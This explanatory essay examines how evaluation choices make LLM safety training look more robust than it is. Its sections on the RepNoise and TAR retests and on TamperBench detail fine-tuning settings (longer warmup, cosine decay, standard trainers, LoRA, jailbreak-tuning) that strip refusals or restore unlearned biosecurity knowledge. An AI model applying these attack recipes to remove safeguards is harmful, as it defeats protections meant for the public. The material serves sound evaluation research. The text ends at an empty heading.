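# Evaluation choices that make safety training look more robust than it is

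## What a robustness claim says and how it is tested

Developers use safety training to teach a language model to refuse harmful requests, or to try to remove dangerous knowledge from it. A robustness claim is a claim that the effects of this training hold up under attack. Such claims matter most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and alter their trained parameters (the weights), and the developer cannot recall released copies. OpenAI made such a claim about its open-weight gpt-oss models when it reported that adversarially retrained versions did not reach high capability thresholds, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The same report treats the real-world strength of such safeguards as uncertain, because reliable tests of them are still hard to run.

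Papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing open-weight models, cites a review of the field for this comparison.

### Refusal, unlearning and what undoes them

Refusal training changes the model's behaviour but leaves the knowledge in its weights. Developers show the model harmful requests paired with refusals, then reward it for answers that human raters prefer. Unlearning aims to remove the knowledge itself. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes versions in which developers collect a "forget set" of texts on the dangerous subject and a "retain set" of texts the model should still handle well. They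 then train the model so that its internal activations on the forget set move towards random noise, while its performance on the retain set holds steady.

Evaluators measure refusal with the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test prompts on which an attack gets a harmful answer. They often measure unlearning with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so a model that has really lost the knowledge should score about 25% by guessing.

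Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, is the most direct way to undo either kind of safety training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which models that had refused every unsafe instruction refused only about 1% after cheap fine-tuning on harmful examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) argues that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard. If so, a defence can only increase the amount of fine-tuning and data needed to undo it, and a robustness claim should state that amount.

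*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets also erodes refusals, though less than fine-tuning on harmful ones does. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found a substantial loss of safety even when the data was school mathematics. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) cites cases in which the damage levelled off after as few as 100 training examples. As a control, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its own answers to the same questions, and harmfulness rose far less. This suggests that the damage comes more from the newness of the data than from the mechanics of fine-tuning.

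Adversarial prompts, or jailbreaks, work without changing the model's weights. The attacker rewords the request, translates it into a rare language, presents it as fiction, or appends a string of characters that a search algorithm found.

### One evaluation from start to finish

The study by Fraser and colleagues is small enough to follow all the way through.

An evaluation starts from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that without one, a claim of robustness is usually either impossible to falsify or trivially false. Qi and colleagues give the example of safes, where a TL-15 rating certifies only that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. In the study by Fraser and colleagues, the "attacker" is a developer with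 no bad intentions who adapts a downloaded model to a task. At the other extreme, Hossain and colleagues assume an attacker who has full access to weights and activations and searches for the most damaging settings. An attack counts only if the model keeps most of its general ability, since a broken model that agrees to everything is of little use to a criminal.

The next part of the test is the attack, which here is a training run. At each step, the software takes a batch of examples and computes which way to move each weight to make the wanted answers more probable. The learning rate sets how far the weights move. The optimizer is the rule that turns the computed directions into changes. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes less computing power because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added alongside them. The random seed is a number that fixes the chance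 elements of a run, such as the order of the examples. Fraser and colleagues used LoRA with the common AdamW optimizer, a learning rate of 0.00002 and batches of 64. They made five passes through 14,624 question-and-answer pairs, or a little over 1,100 steps, and repeated each run with five seeds. They never varied the learning rate, so their results don't show what a higher one would have done.

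The evaluator then gives the altered model harmful prompts. Fraser and colleagues took 440 from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, ten for each of 44 risk categories. The evaluator chooses both the prompts and their format. A chat model is trained on messages wrapped in a chat template, which uses special markers to show where the user's turn begins and where the answer should start. The model may behave differently if it is given only the bare question.

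At each step of its answer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the decoding method picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so in principle each prompt has one answer. Sampling picks at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are picked. Fraser and colleagues ran their models at temperature 0, which amounts to greedy decoding, and at 0.7. Chat products normally sample, but most jailbreak research uses greedy decoding alone, according to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026).

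All this produced 432 sets of answers to the 440 prompts, or about 190,000 answers, which is too many for people to read. So a judge, usually another language model, labels each answer as harmful or harmless. The choice of judge can affect the result more than anything else. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A judge that only checked for the absence of refusal phrases scored the attack as successful in 144 of 150 cases, while a language model with a detailed scoring guide found 4 successes. The researchers looked at 50 of the answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which explained the gap. That is an extreme case, but Beyer and colleagues found gaps of up to 25% for particular attacks when they compared two respectable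 judges on more than five million answers.

The last step is to compute the attack success rate (ASR). With one answer per prompt, this is the number of harmful answers divided by the number of prompts. With several, the evaluator has to decide whether one harmful answer is enough to count the prompt as broken. Most attack studies that allow several tries use this rule, so their ASR is the share of prompts broken, not the share of attempts that succeed.

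### Why a narrow test understates the harm

Let A be the set of all attacks that the threat model allows, and let H(a) be the harm after attack a, for instance the ASR. Write Hmax(A) for the largest value of H(a) over every attack in A. A claim of robustness is a claim about this maximum: Hmax(A) ≤ c, for some acceptable level c. No evaluator can try everything in A. The evaluator tries a smaller set T and observes Hmax(T). Because every attack in T is also in A,

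Hmax(T) ≤ Hmax(A).

Adding an attack to T can raise the left-hand side but never lower it. A test therefore gives a lower bound on the worst case, while the claim requires an upper bound. A single result above c refutes the claim, but no number of failed attacks proves it. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" for this reason.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, made the same argument for image classifiers. They compared the true risk, which takes the worst input in a given neighbourhood, with the risk measured against one attack, and named the difference "obscurity". This difference can account for nearly all of a defence's measured robustness. One defence had 75% accuracy under the kind of attack its designers had used and 0% under a stronger one.

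In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied an unlearning method called representation rerouting to a language model that had scored 70% on the biology part of WMDP, and the score fell to 26%. The best of five prompt attacks raised it to 28%, while the best of six attacks on weights or activations raised it to 66%. An evaluator who tried only the prompt attacks would have reported a rise of two points. The 66% score refutes a claim of robustness for a model that anyone can download, but not a claim whose threat model covers only people who type into a chat window.

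An evaluator cannot close the gap by trying every prompt, since there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe, as Che and colleagues observe. Establishing a ceiling requires a mathematical proof. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) pairs attacks with such proofs, called certificates. Its attacks also show that a floor alone offers little reassurance, because deterministic defences that did well against an attacker without access to them dropped to nearly 0% robustness against one with full access.

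The inequality holds for the true values of H, but an inaccurate judge can push a measured value above the true one. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge correctly flags and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. In the paper's example, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60% because the mix of missed harmful answers and wrongly flagged harmless ones differs between the systems. So a published ASR may be too high for the attack the evaluator tried and still too low for attacks nobody tried.

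### Noise, and the best of several runs

Untried attacks cause bias, an error in the same direction every time. Noise varies from run to run and can make a defence look better or worse than it is. In the most extreme case that Fraser and colleagues found, the same model with the same data and settings ended with a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. Averaging over more runs reduces noise but doesn't correct the bias from attacks missing from T. A confidence interval, the usual way of reporting noise, doesn't account for that bias either.

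Noise turns into bias once somebody picks among the runs. Suppose each try succeeds with probability q, independently of the others. One try fails with probability 1 − q, and all of k tries fail with probability (1 − q)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^k.

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of q = 1%. An attacker with one try succeeds 1% of the time, but with 90 tries the chance of at least one success rises to about 60%, even though each try still has a 1% chance.

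The same formula applies when researchers choose which run to publish. Any one run has an even chance of landing on the favourable side of the median. With five runs, the chance that at least one lands there is 1 − 0.5^5, or 97%. Publishing only the best run therefore turns random variation into a bias in the defence's favour. This can happen without dishonesty, since a team that adjusts its defence until the test run looks good has made the same selection. When Qi and colleagues retested two defences, RepNoise and TAR, the published scores lay within the spread of the repeated runs, but the worst runs came close to an undefended model.

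Applying the formula to an average success rate can overstate the risk, because prompts differ. Suppose half the prompts never succeed and the other half succeed 20% of the time, for an average of 10%. Using 10% in the formula gives a 65% chance of success in ten tries, but the true figure is about 45%, because repeating the first half never helps. For this reason, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) let q vary from prompt to prompt in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They also conclude that tests with a single try underestimate the risk. The formula also assumes that tries are independent, but real attackers learn from their failures. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around 50% when they had ten attempts. If each try were independent and equally likely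 to succeed, that would mean about 7% per attempt, which on its own would make the model seem fairly safe.

### Accident and attack

Whether an ordinary user will break the safety training by accident is an average-case question, which an evaluator can answer by sampling typical users, data and settings and computing the mean. Sampling fails for the worst-case question of whether anyone can break it on purpose, because random trials can miss rare failures and attackers do not choose at random. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, by the earlier formula with a very small q. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) write in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that a route to failure arising by chance once in a million times may work every time for someone who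 controls it.

They also warn against the opposite mistake of dismissing a safeguard because attackers get past it. It may still prevent a good deal of accidental harm. A defence that keeps refusals intact when a company trains a model on its customer-service records is worth having, provided nobody presents it as protection against a determined attacker.

An evaluator can answer both questions with the same data by keeping all of it. In the five-seed experiment of Fraser and colleagues, the mean across seeds estimates the score a developer should expect from a randomly chosen seed. The highest score, 0.82 in their most extreme case, is a lower bound on what someone can get by trying several seeds and keeping the worst model.

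## Choosing the attacker's fine-tuning settings

Anyone who tests a defence against fine-tuning has to choose a learning rate, a schedule, a number of steps and a program to run the training, and these choices are part of the attack. Settings that strip the safety training from an ordinary model can fail on a defended one for reasons that a more careful attacker would easily fix. An evaluator who stops there will wrongly report that the model is robust. This happened with two defences published in 2024, RepNoise and TAR. Qi and colleagues then attacked the released models with slightly different settings.

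### How RepNoise works

In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) try to remove the harmful knowledge that refusal training leaves behind. Their method, RepNoise, changes the model's representations, which are the internal activations a text produces as it passes through the network's layers. They consider a defence viable if harmful fine-tuning takes more training steps than the attacker's budget allows, even if it would succeed with more steps.

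To build the defence, they train the model to minimise

L = L_harmless + α · L_noise − β · L_harmful.

L_harmless is the model's prediction error on harmless text, and keeping it low preserves the model's usefulness. L_harmful is the prediction error on harmful answers. Because of the minus sign, training raises this error and makes the harmful answers improbable. L_noise measures how far the representations of harmful text are from random noise. The constants α and β weight the last two terms.

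When Rosati and colleagues trained the defence without the noise term, the weights changed mostly in the last layers, and fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples made the model about as harmful as one with no defence. They therefore apply the noise term at every layer. The protection also disappeared when they froze the earliest layers while training the defence.

In their main test, they applied RepNoise to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open-weight chat model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs, at learning rates of 0.00003, 0.00006 and 0.00008. The pairs came from BeaverTails, a dataset of about 330,000 pairs that crowdworkers had labelled safe or unsafe. A classifier scored the model's answers to harmful questions from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The undefended model started at 0.05 and ended between 0.47 and 0.74, depending on the attack. The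 defended model never scored above 0.13. It could still learn harmless tasks, such as turning restaurant descriptions into structured data, as well as the undefended model could.

Rosati and colleagues used experiments on the undefended model to choose the attacker's three learning rates. Below 0.00003, the attack did little harm even to that model. At 0.0005, the model's text stopped making sense. They write that they picked three values from the range in between "arbitrarily", for convenience, and they tried several others in an appendix. They searched much more widely for the defender's settings, with five values for one weight in the formula, six for the other, seven learning rates and three training lengths. That makes 630 combinations if they ran them all, compared with six attacks in the main test.

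A search like this finds the defence that does best against those particular attacks, but it shows little about how well that defence would do against an attacker who can also search for better fine-tuning settings.

### How TAR works

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduces TAR, short for "tampering attack resistance". Its main use is to keep knowledge relevant to biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks out of an open-weight model, even after an attacker fine-tunes it. The training has two stages.

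The first stage is a form of unlearning called Random Mapping. Each token of a dangerous text gets its own fixed random vector, and training turns the model's activations towards that vector. On its own, this stage reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions to 27%, close to guessing. Fine-tuning attacks easily undid this, bringing average accuracy back up to 62%.

The second stage is meant to make the unlearning last. It uses meta-learning, which means training a model based on how it will respond to later training. Researchers normally use meta-learning to find starting weights that help a model learn new tasks quickly, but Tamirisa and colleagues look for weights that make it learn the dangerous task badly. They simulate an attack by fine-tuning the model for 64 steps, and at points along the way they measure the entropy of its predictions on dangerous text.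 Entropy measures uncertainty and is highest when the model considers every token equally likely. They then adjust the original weights so that the same attack would leave the model more uncertain, with a further loss term to protect its general ability. They repeat this process 750 times.

The adjustment needs a shortcut. If θ stands for the original weights and Δ for the total change that the attack makes to them, the attacked weights are

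θ′ = θ + Δ.

Changing θ would also change Δ, because the attack would take a different path. Computing that effect exactly would mean tracing it back through every step of the attack, for a model with eight billion weights. Tamirisa and colleagues treat Δ as a constant instead. They compute the direction in which to move the attacked weights θ′ to raise the entropy, and move the original weights θ in that direction.

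The biosecurity training simulated six attacks, which differed only in their data and learning rate (0.00002 or 0.00004). All six used the AdamW optimizer, trained all of the model's weights, and ran without warmup, so the learning rate was at full strength from the first step.

In the original version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, based on tests with 28 attacks. Qi and colleagues point out that most of these were the same kind of fine-tuning with different settings. In a revised version, Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance to "hundreds of steps" and test 26 attacks. They report that accuracy on the biosecurity questions averaged 35% after the attacks, compared with 65% for an earlier unlearning method called RMU and 71% for the undefended model. Even before any attack, the defence lowered accuracy on a general knowledge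 test, with biology-related subjects left out, from 67% to 55%.

### The design of the retest

Qi and colleagues attacked the models that the two teams had released rather than training their own, so a failure could not be blamed on a poor copy of the defence. They used the Llama-2-7B-Chat model described above for RepNoise and the biosecurity version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct for TAR. The TAR team had released its model twice, and at that team's request, Qi and colleagues used the second release for most of their results.

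Qi and colleagues also kept to the threat models of the two original papers, which assume an attacker who has the weights and fine-tunes them but doesn't edit them in other ways, such as by deleting parts of the network. For RepNoise, they stayed mostly with the learning rates that the defence was supposed to withstand. They measured harm as the original papers did, with the BeaverTails classifier for RepNoise and with accuracy on the 1,273 biosecurity questions of WMDP for TAR. They ran each attack five times, first with the original authors' code and then with their own, and consulted both teams to check that they had reimplemented the methods correctly.

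For TAR they used six sets of attack settings, four from the original paper and two new ones.

| Settings | Training text | Learning-rate schedule | Batch size | Weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1 | Forget set | Constant | 32 | All |
| Original 2 | Forget set | Constant | 64 | All |
| Original 3 | Forget set | 30 steps of warmup, then constant | 64 | All |
| Original 4 | Forget set | Constant | 64 | LoRA |
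| New 1 | Forget set | 100 steps of warmup, then cosine decay | 64 | All |
| New 2 | Retain set | 100 steps of warmup, then cosine decay | 64 | All |

The optimizer was AdamW in all six cases. The full learning rate was always 0.00002, and every run lasted 1,000 steps. What Qi and colleagues changed in their new attack on the forget set was the schedule, and in a separate comparison they changed the software that ran the training. (The last row of the table tests whether harmless text can also bring the knowledge back, which it largely did.)

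### A longer warmup and a falling learning rate

A schedule sets how the learning rate changes during a run. With a linear warmup of W steps, the learning rate at step t is t/W of its full value until the warmup ends. At step 10, the learning rate is at its full value with no warmup, a third of that with 30 warmup steps, and a tenth with 100. After the warmup, a constant schedule keeps the learning rate at its full value, while cosine decay lowers it along a smooth curve towards zero. Warmup and cosine decay are both common in ordinary model training, where engineers use them to keep a run stable.

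The TAR paper reported that the attack with 30 steps of warmup failed completely. In the retest, the attack's results varied widely from run to run, and it sometimes failed. Qi and colleagues then lengthened the warmup to 100 steps and replaced the constant learning rate with cosine decay. With the same text, batch size, optimizer and number of steps, the attack succeeded consistently and restored most of the lost accuracy on the biosecurity questions. The new schedule also helped recover accuracy on WMDP's chemical security and cybersecurity questions.

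Qi and colleagues estimate that the stronger and weaker attacks each took about 8.8 × 10^17 arithmetic operations. So a defender cannot argue that the retest gave the attacker more computing power than the original threat model allowed.

The new settings changed the warmup and the decay together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Qi and colleagues' loss curves suggest that the warmup mattered more.

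### The training software

Both original teams had written their own trainer, the program that runs the fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks with the SFT (supervised fine-tuning) Trainer from Hugging Face, a company whose open-source tools are standard in the field. Many developers have used and corrected this trainer, so a real attacker would probably use it.

With the standard trainer, the model defended by RepNoise became as harmful as the undefended one, at learning rates where Rosati and colleagues had reported scores of 0.13 or less.

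In the main text of the retest, Qi and colleagues attribute this to the trainer alone, but their appendix lists other changes. The original code computed the prediction error on every token of an example, including the question and the padding, which is filler that brings all the examples in a batch to the same length. Part of each update therefore taught the model to predict questions and filler. Qi and colleagues counted only the error on the answers, which are what an attacker cares about. They also sampled the model's answers at a temperature of 0.9, whereas the original test used greedy decoding. The comparison shows that a better implementation of the attack defeats RepNoise, but not how much of the improvement came from the trainer, the corrected error calculation or the change in decoding.

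The comparison for TAR is cleaner because Qi and colleagues kept the original method of counting the error on all the text except the padding. The effect was in the same direction. Attacks using the standard trainer were generally more stable and more successful, and the attack with the new schedule improved further.

They found another flaw in the RepNoise test: about 75% of the test questions also appeared in the sets used to train the defence and the attack. To find out whether this mattered, they put together 4,986 new attack examples and 699 new test questions with no overlap. The defended and undefended models again ended up about equally harmful.

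Errors of this sort are hard for a defence's developers to notice because a bug that weakens the attack produces the results they were hoping for. They are more likely to catch a bug that weakens the defence, since bad results prompt them to look for a cause.

### LoRA

Two of the original attacks on TAR, the second and fourth in the table, differed only in that the fourth used LoRA. Tamirisa and colleagues had already reported that LoRA largely broke their defence, and Qi and colleagues got the same result.

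LoRA is an ordinary way to fine-tune a model. In the retest it needed about 20% fewer arithmetic operations than the matching run on all the weights, so an attacker with little money would probably try it first. None of the simulated attacks in TAR's training used LoRA, and it made up only 2 of the 28 attacks in the original test, so its success barely affected the average the paper reported. If a threat model allows fine-tuning without mentioning LoRA, it has to include LoRA attacks, and the original paper already contained a successful one.

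### Why the first steps decided the outcome

The retest may also explain why some attacks on TAR failed. Qi and colleagues plotted the attacker's loss, meaning the model's prediction error on the dangerous text, for three of the runs. In the first and third of the original attacks, the loss jumped within the first few steps. The gradients, which determine how the optimizer changes each weight, were extremely large at that point. Qi and colleagues suspect that these gradients changed the weights so drastically that the model broke. With the new schedule, most of the jump disappeared and the loss fell smoothly to zero.

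The new settings made the start of training much gentler. Over the first 30 steps, the learning rates add up to 30 times the full value with no warmup, about 15 times with a 30-step warmup, and less than 5 times with a 100-step warmup. Cosine decay makes almost no difference this early because it begins only after the warmup, and at step 200 the learning rate is still about 97% of its full value. If the damage happens in the first few steps, the longer warmup prevented it, though the decay may have helped later.

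So TAR may have protected the knowledge mainly by making a naive training run destroy the model, rather than by removing the knowledge. That would protect only against attackers who don't know how to stabilise a run or don't bother to.

Tamirisa and colleagues report results that fit this account. When TAR kept accuracy on the dangerous questions low after an attack, accuracy on the harmless subjects was also low, whereas it stayed high with many of the other defences they tested. They consider this acceptable because it is the attacker's job to keep the model working. That is partly fair, but an attacker who ends up with a broken model will normally change the settings and try again.

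The design of the defence may have encouraged the instability. Every simulated attack began at the full learning rate rather than building up to it, so training rewarded starting weights from which abrupt first steps do damage. Qi and colleagues add that one might expect this instability from a method that maximises entropy after an attack, since a model that produces gibberish has high entropy. Tamirisa and colleagues had seen a related problem while developing TAR. An earlier design maximised the attacker's prediction error directly, and the error exploded in the first few steps of the simulated attack but was low again later. They therefore switched to entropy, and the attacker's error then stayed high for all 64 steps.

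The same account would explain how training against attacks of 64 steps could seem to give resistance to thousands. In one test by Tamirisa and colleagues, the attacker's loss stopped falling after about 200 steps and stayed high until the run ended at step 1,000. They saw this as evidence that the defence generalises far beyond the attacks it was trained on. But if the first few updates wreck the model, the remaining steps are mostly wasted, whether there are 500 or 5,000. The number of steps is then a poor measure of how hard the defence is to remove for an attacker who avoids the early damage.

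Qi and colleagues suspect that large gradients break the model, but they did not test this separately. AdamW also scales its updates by the recent size of the gradients, which should reduce the effect of a sudden spike, so the link is less direct than it would be with a simpler optimizer. The best evidence for the link is that a single change to the schedule removed most of the jump in the loss and also made the attack reliable.

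The explanation doesn't apply to RepNoise either, because the attacks in that paper already used cosine decay and a warmup over the first 10% of the run, and Qi and colleagues kept both when they broke the defence with the standard trainer. However, some of RepNoise's good results did come from broken models. Rosati and colleagues tried additional learning rates in an appendix. The defended model scored a perfect 0.00 at both 0.00004 and 0.00007, but they marked both results as cases where the text had stopped making sense. The undefended model scored above 0.70 at the same learning rates and still wrote fluently. Someone reading only the scores would take the two zeros for the defence's best results.

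### Cheap checks on an attack

An evaluator can catch much of this before trying many settings. The simplest check is to look at the attacker's training loss. If it jumps at the start or never comes down, the training run has failed, and the result is weak evidence of what a competent attacker could do. The evaluator should then fix the run, as they would when training a model for a customer. Every trainer already records the loss, so the check takes almost no extra work.

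Qi and colleagues recommend running the attack with widely used and tested software. This doesn't guarantee a strong attack, but it removes a source of error that makes the defence look stronger than it is. It also makes results easier to compare. Dozens of defences have appeared within a few years, and Hossain and colleagues complain that papers use different attacks, threat models and measures.

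They also ask authors either to test all the settings that their threat model allows or to narrow the claim to what they tested. A narrower claim is honest but can be of little practical use. For example, "resists fine-tuning at a constant learning rate" might have been a defensible description of some of TAR's results, but it would not have helped a company decide whether to release a model, because nobody can make an attacker keep the learning rate constant.

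Defenders can also strengthen a defence against a setting that breaks it by adding that setting to the simulated attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues did this with an attack that trained first on harmless text and then on dangerous text. Accuracy on the biosecurity questions after such attacks fell from 59% to 30%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 45% to 35%. Simulating attacks with a long warmup might also help, but neither paper tests this. Even if it worked, an attacker could still pick a different attack.

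### What the original authors had disclosed

Both teams disclosed weaknesses in their methods. Rosati and colleagues write in a footnote to their main results that stronger attacks with a thorough search over settings can still succeed, and that RepNoise is not yet a comprehensive defence. They add in the limitations section that higher learning rates and more data can defeat it. In an appendix, they report that with 10,000 examples and a learning rate of 0.0003, the harmfulness score reached 0.74, the same as the undefended model's highest score in the main test. Training on the data twice also broke the defence at learning rates of 0.00008 and above. They say they left these attacks out of the main results to show settings in which the competing defences had some success.

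That is a reasonable way to compare defences with each other, but a poor way to show how strong an attack any of them can withstand. The learning rate that broke RepNoise was less than four times the highest one in the main table, and a reader who saw only the table would not have known that the limit was so close. In their retest, Qi and colleagues broke RepNoise even at learning rates inside the range where it had appeared to hold.

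An earlier result had also cast doubt on RepNoise's robustness. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned several refusal-trained models on harmful conversations, attacks succeeded on 74.5% of test prompts for a RepNoise model and 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. The two models differed in size and generation, so the small difference in success rates is not meaningful, but the RepNoise model showed no sign of unusual resistance.

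Tamirisa and colleagues also report that TAR's robustness varies against LoRA and against some learning rates that were not among the simulated attacks, which they attribute to the method's sensitivity to the attacks it trains on. They add that tamper resistance raises an attacker's initial costs but that attackers can eventually get around it.

After investigating the retest results, they confirmed that TAR's robustness at 1,000 steps changes with the order of the training data. They based the revised claim on 500 steps, where they found the robustness consistent against nearly all of their attacks. However, none of the 26 attacks behind that claim has a warmup longer than 30 steps. The attack with 100 steps of warmup ran for 1,000 steps in the retest, so whether it would also succeed within 500 is unknown. The wider problem seems to persist, judging by the title of a more recent paper,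 *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026).

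## Searching many attack settings under a utility constraint

Qi and colleagues manually found the settings that broke RepNoise and TAR. This took expertise and covered only two defences. An evaluator can instead use a program that runs the attack many times with different settings, scores each altered model and keeps the most harmful one. The program must search again for each combination of model and attack, because settings that remove one model's refusals can fail on another. TamperBench, the toolkit by Hossain and colleagues, works this way.

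### How TamperBench searches

The main test covers 21 open-weight models with up to about eight billion parameters. Sixteen are ordinary models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The other five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each with an added defence such as TAR. For these five, Hossain and colleagues used the weights the defences' developers had released.

Six of the nine attacks train the model on harmful examples. Two of these are plain fine-tuning, one on all the weights and one with LoRA. A third uses the same examples in French, and the other three are forms of "jailbreak-tuning", which builds a jailbreak prompt into the training examples. Two more train on passages from books to represent accidental damage. The ninth alters the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing the weights.

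For the eight fine-tuning attacks, the program chooses among these settings:

| Setting | Values searched |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | Anything from 0.000001 to 0.001 |
| Training steps | 16, 64, 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Constant or cosine |
| Chat template | Three formats |
| LoRA rank (the size of the added matrices) | 8, 16, 32 or 64 |

The optimizer (AdamW), the batch size (16) and the number of training examples (1,350) stay fixed.

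Each pairing of model and attack gets 40 trials. In each trial, the program picks a combination of settings, runs the attack and gives the altered model two tests. The first is StrongREJECT, a set of harmful prompts with its own scoring method. A judge model checks whether each answer is a refusal and grades how specific and convincing it is, and these grades combine into a score from 0 (harmless) to 1. The second is a sample of 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a ten-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning.

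The search software, Optuna, uses the scores from earlier trials to estimate which settings are likely to do more harm, and tries more of those. After 40 trials, Hossain and colleagues discard every run that lowered the MMLU-Pro score by more than 10% of its original value, so a model that started at 45% must still score at least 40.5%. They take the most harmful of the remaining runs as the result.

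The search takes a lot of compute. Eight attacks on 21 models with 40 trials each come to 6,720 training runs. The ninth attack takes seven to eight times as much compute per run as fine-tuning, so it used settings from an earlier paper instead of a search.

### What the searches found

For every model, at least one attack within the utility limit raised the harm score above 0.74. The undefended 7- and 8-billion-parameter models reached 0.86 to 0.90, though Mistral-7B-Instruct already scored 0.64 before any attack. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most harmful attack on 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84, compared with 0.82 for plain fine-tuning of all the weights and 0.81 for plain fine-tuning with LoRA. Larger models were no more robust in a smaller test with 30 trials. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 after LoRA training on only 64 harmful examples.

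TAR had the clearest effect of the five released defences, lowering the worst-case score from 0.88 to 0.76. But the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of this loss was due to formatting, because 22% of the model's answers did not include an option letter. A lenient grader that accepted answers in words raised the score to 0.24, while the other released defences all kept at least 0.40.

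The low starting point also weakens the utility limit. A 10% relative drop from 0.18 leaves about 0.16, which is not far above the 0.10 expected from guessing. An attacked TAR model can therefore pass the check and still be nearly useless. A reader comparing two defences needs the capability scores as well as the change in them.

TAR looks better on average than in the worst case. Hossain and colleagues also scored the answers with a small model trained to imitate the StrongREJECT judge. The average score after malicious attacks was 0.41 for TAR and 0.76 for the undefended model. TAR therefore makes many attacks less effective and might force an attacker to search longer, but it offers much less protection once the attacker has found the strongest settings.

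The other released defences did little against malicious attacks. CRL, which trains the model to group its representations of harmful prompts together, had a worst-case score of 0.87, compared with 0.88 with no defence. In an earlier abstract, Hossain and colleagues named "Triplet", apparently the same method, as a leading defence, which is consistent with this result because the best of several defences may still fail.

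They also rebuilt seven defences from published descriptions or code and applied each to three models, with similar results. These failures are weaker evidence than the failures of released models, because a rebuilt defence may differ from the original. They could not show that their version of one defence, RSN-Tune, protected even against benign fine-tuning, although the original code did no better when they ran it. For another, CTRL, they cut the training from 50 passes through the data to five because the longer run ruined the model.

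### Why the attack must leave the model useful

Without a limit on lost ability, a search can select an attack that makes the model much less capable, as TamperBench's results for Qwen3-8B show. The model originally answered 59% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly. When Hossain and colleagues selected the most harmful full fine-tuning run regardless of its other effects, accuracy fell to 18%. StrongREJECT scores may not reflect this loss because a fluent wrong answer can still seem specific and convincing.

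Other judges can make cruder errors. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small chat models on a multiple-choice science test. One model then answered harmful requests mostly with a single character. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled many of these answers unsafe, although they contained nothing useful. Across the team's versions of this model, harmfulness scores rose as the text became less coherent.

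The limit therefore helps avoid overstating the harm, but its exact value is a judgement. Relaxing it from 10% to 20% raised the harm scores further, especially for two of the smaller Qwen models. Some real attackers would accept a bigger loss of ability. Someone who wants abusive messages has little need for a model that can pass a physics exam, though most of the original ability is necessary for help with a difficult technical task. Publishing the results at several limits, as Hossain and colleagues do, lets readers choose the one that fits their threat model.

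A skilled attacker may be able to remove a model's refusals without reducing its capabilities. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI attacked its own gpt-oss model before release. OpenAI rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests and, after mild tuning of the settings, brought refusals close to zero while maintaining its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

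MMLU-Pro is also only one measure of usefulness. In the TamperBench runs where MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10%, scores on four other tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions fell by as much in 79% to 89% of cases. But changes in MMLU-Pro scores did not correlate with changes in scores on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills. An evaluator concerned about biological misuse should therefore set the limit on a biology test.

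### What forty trials can miss

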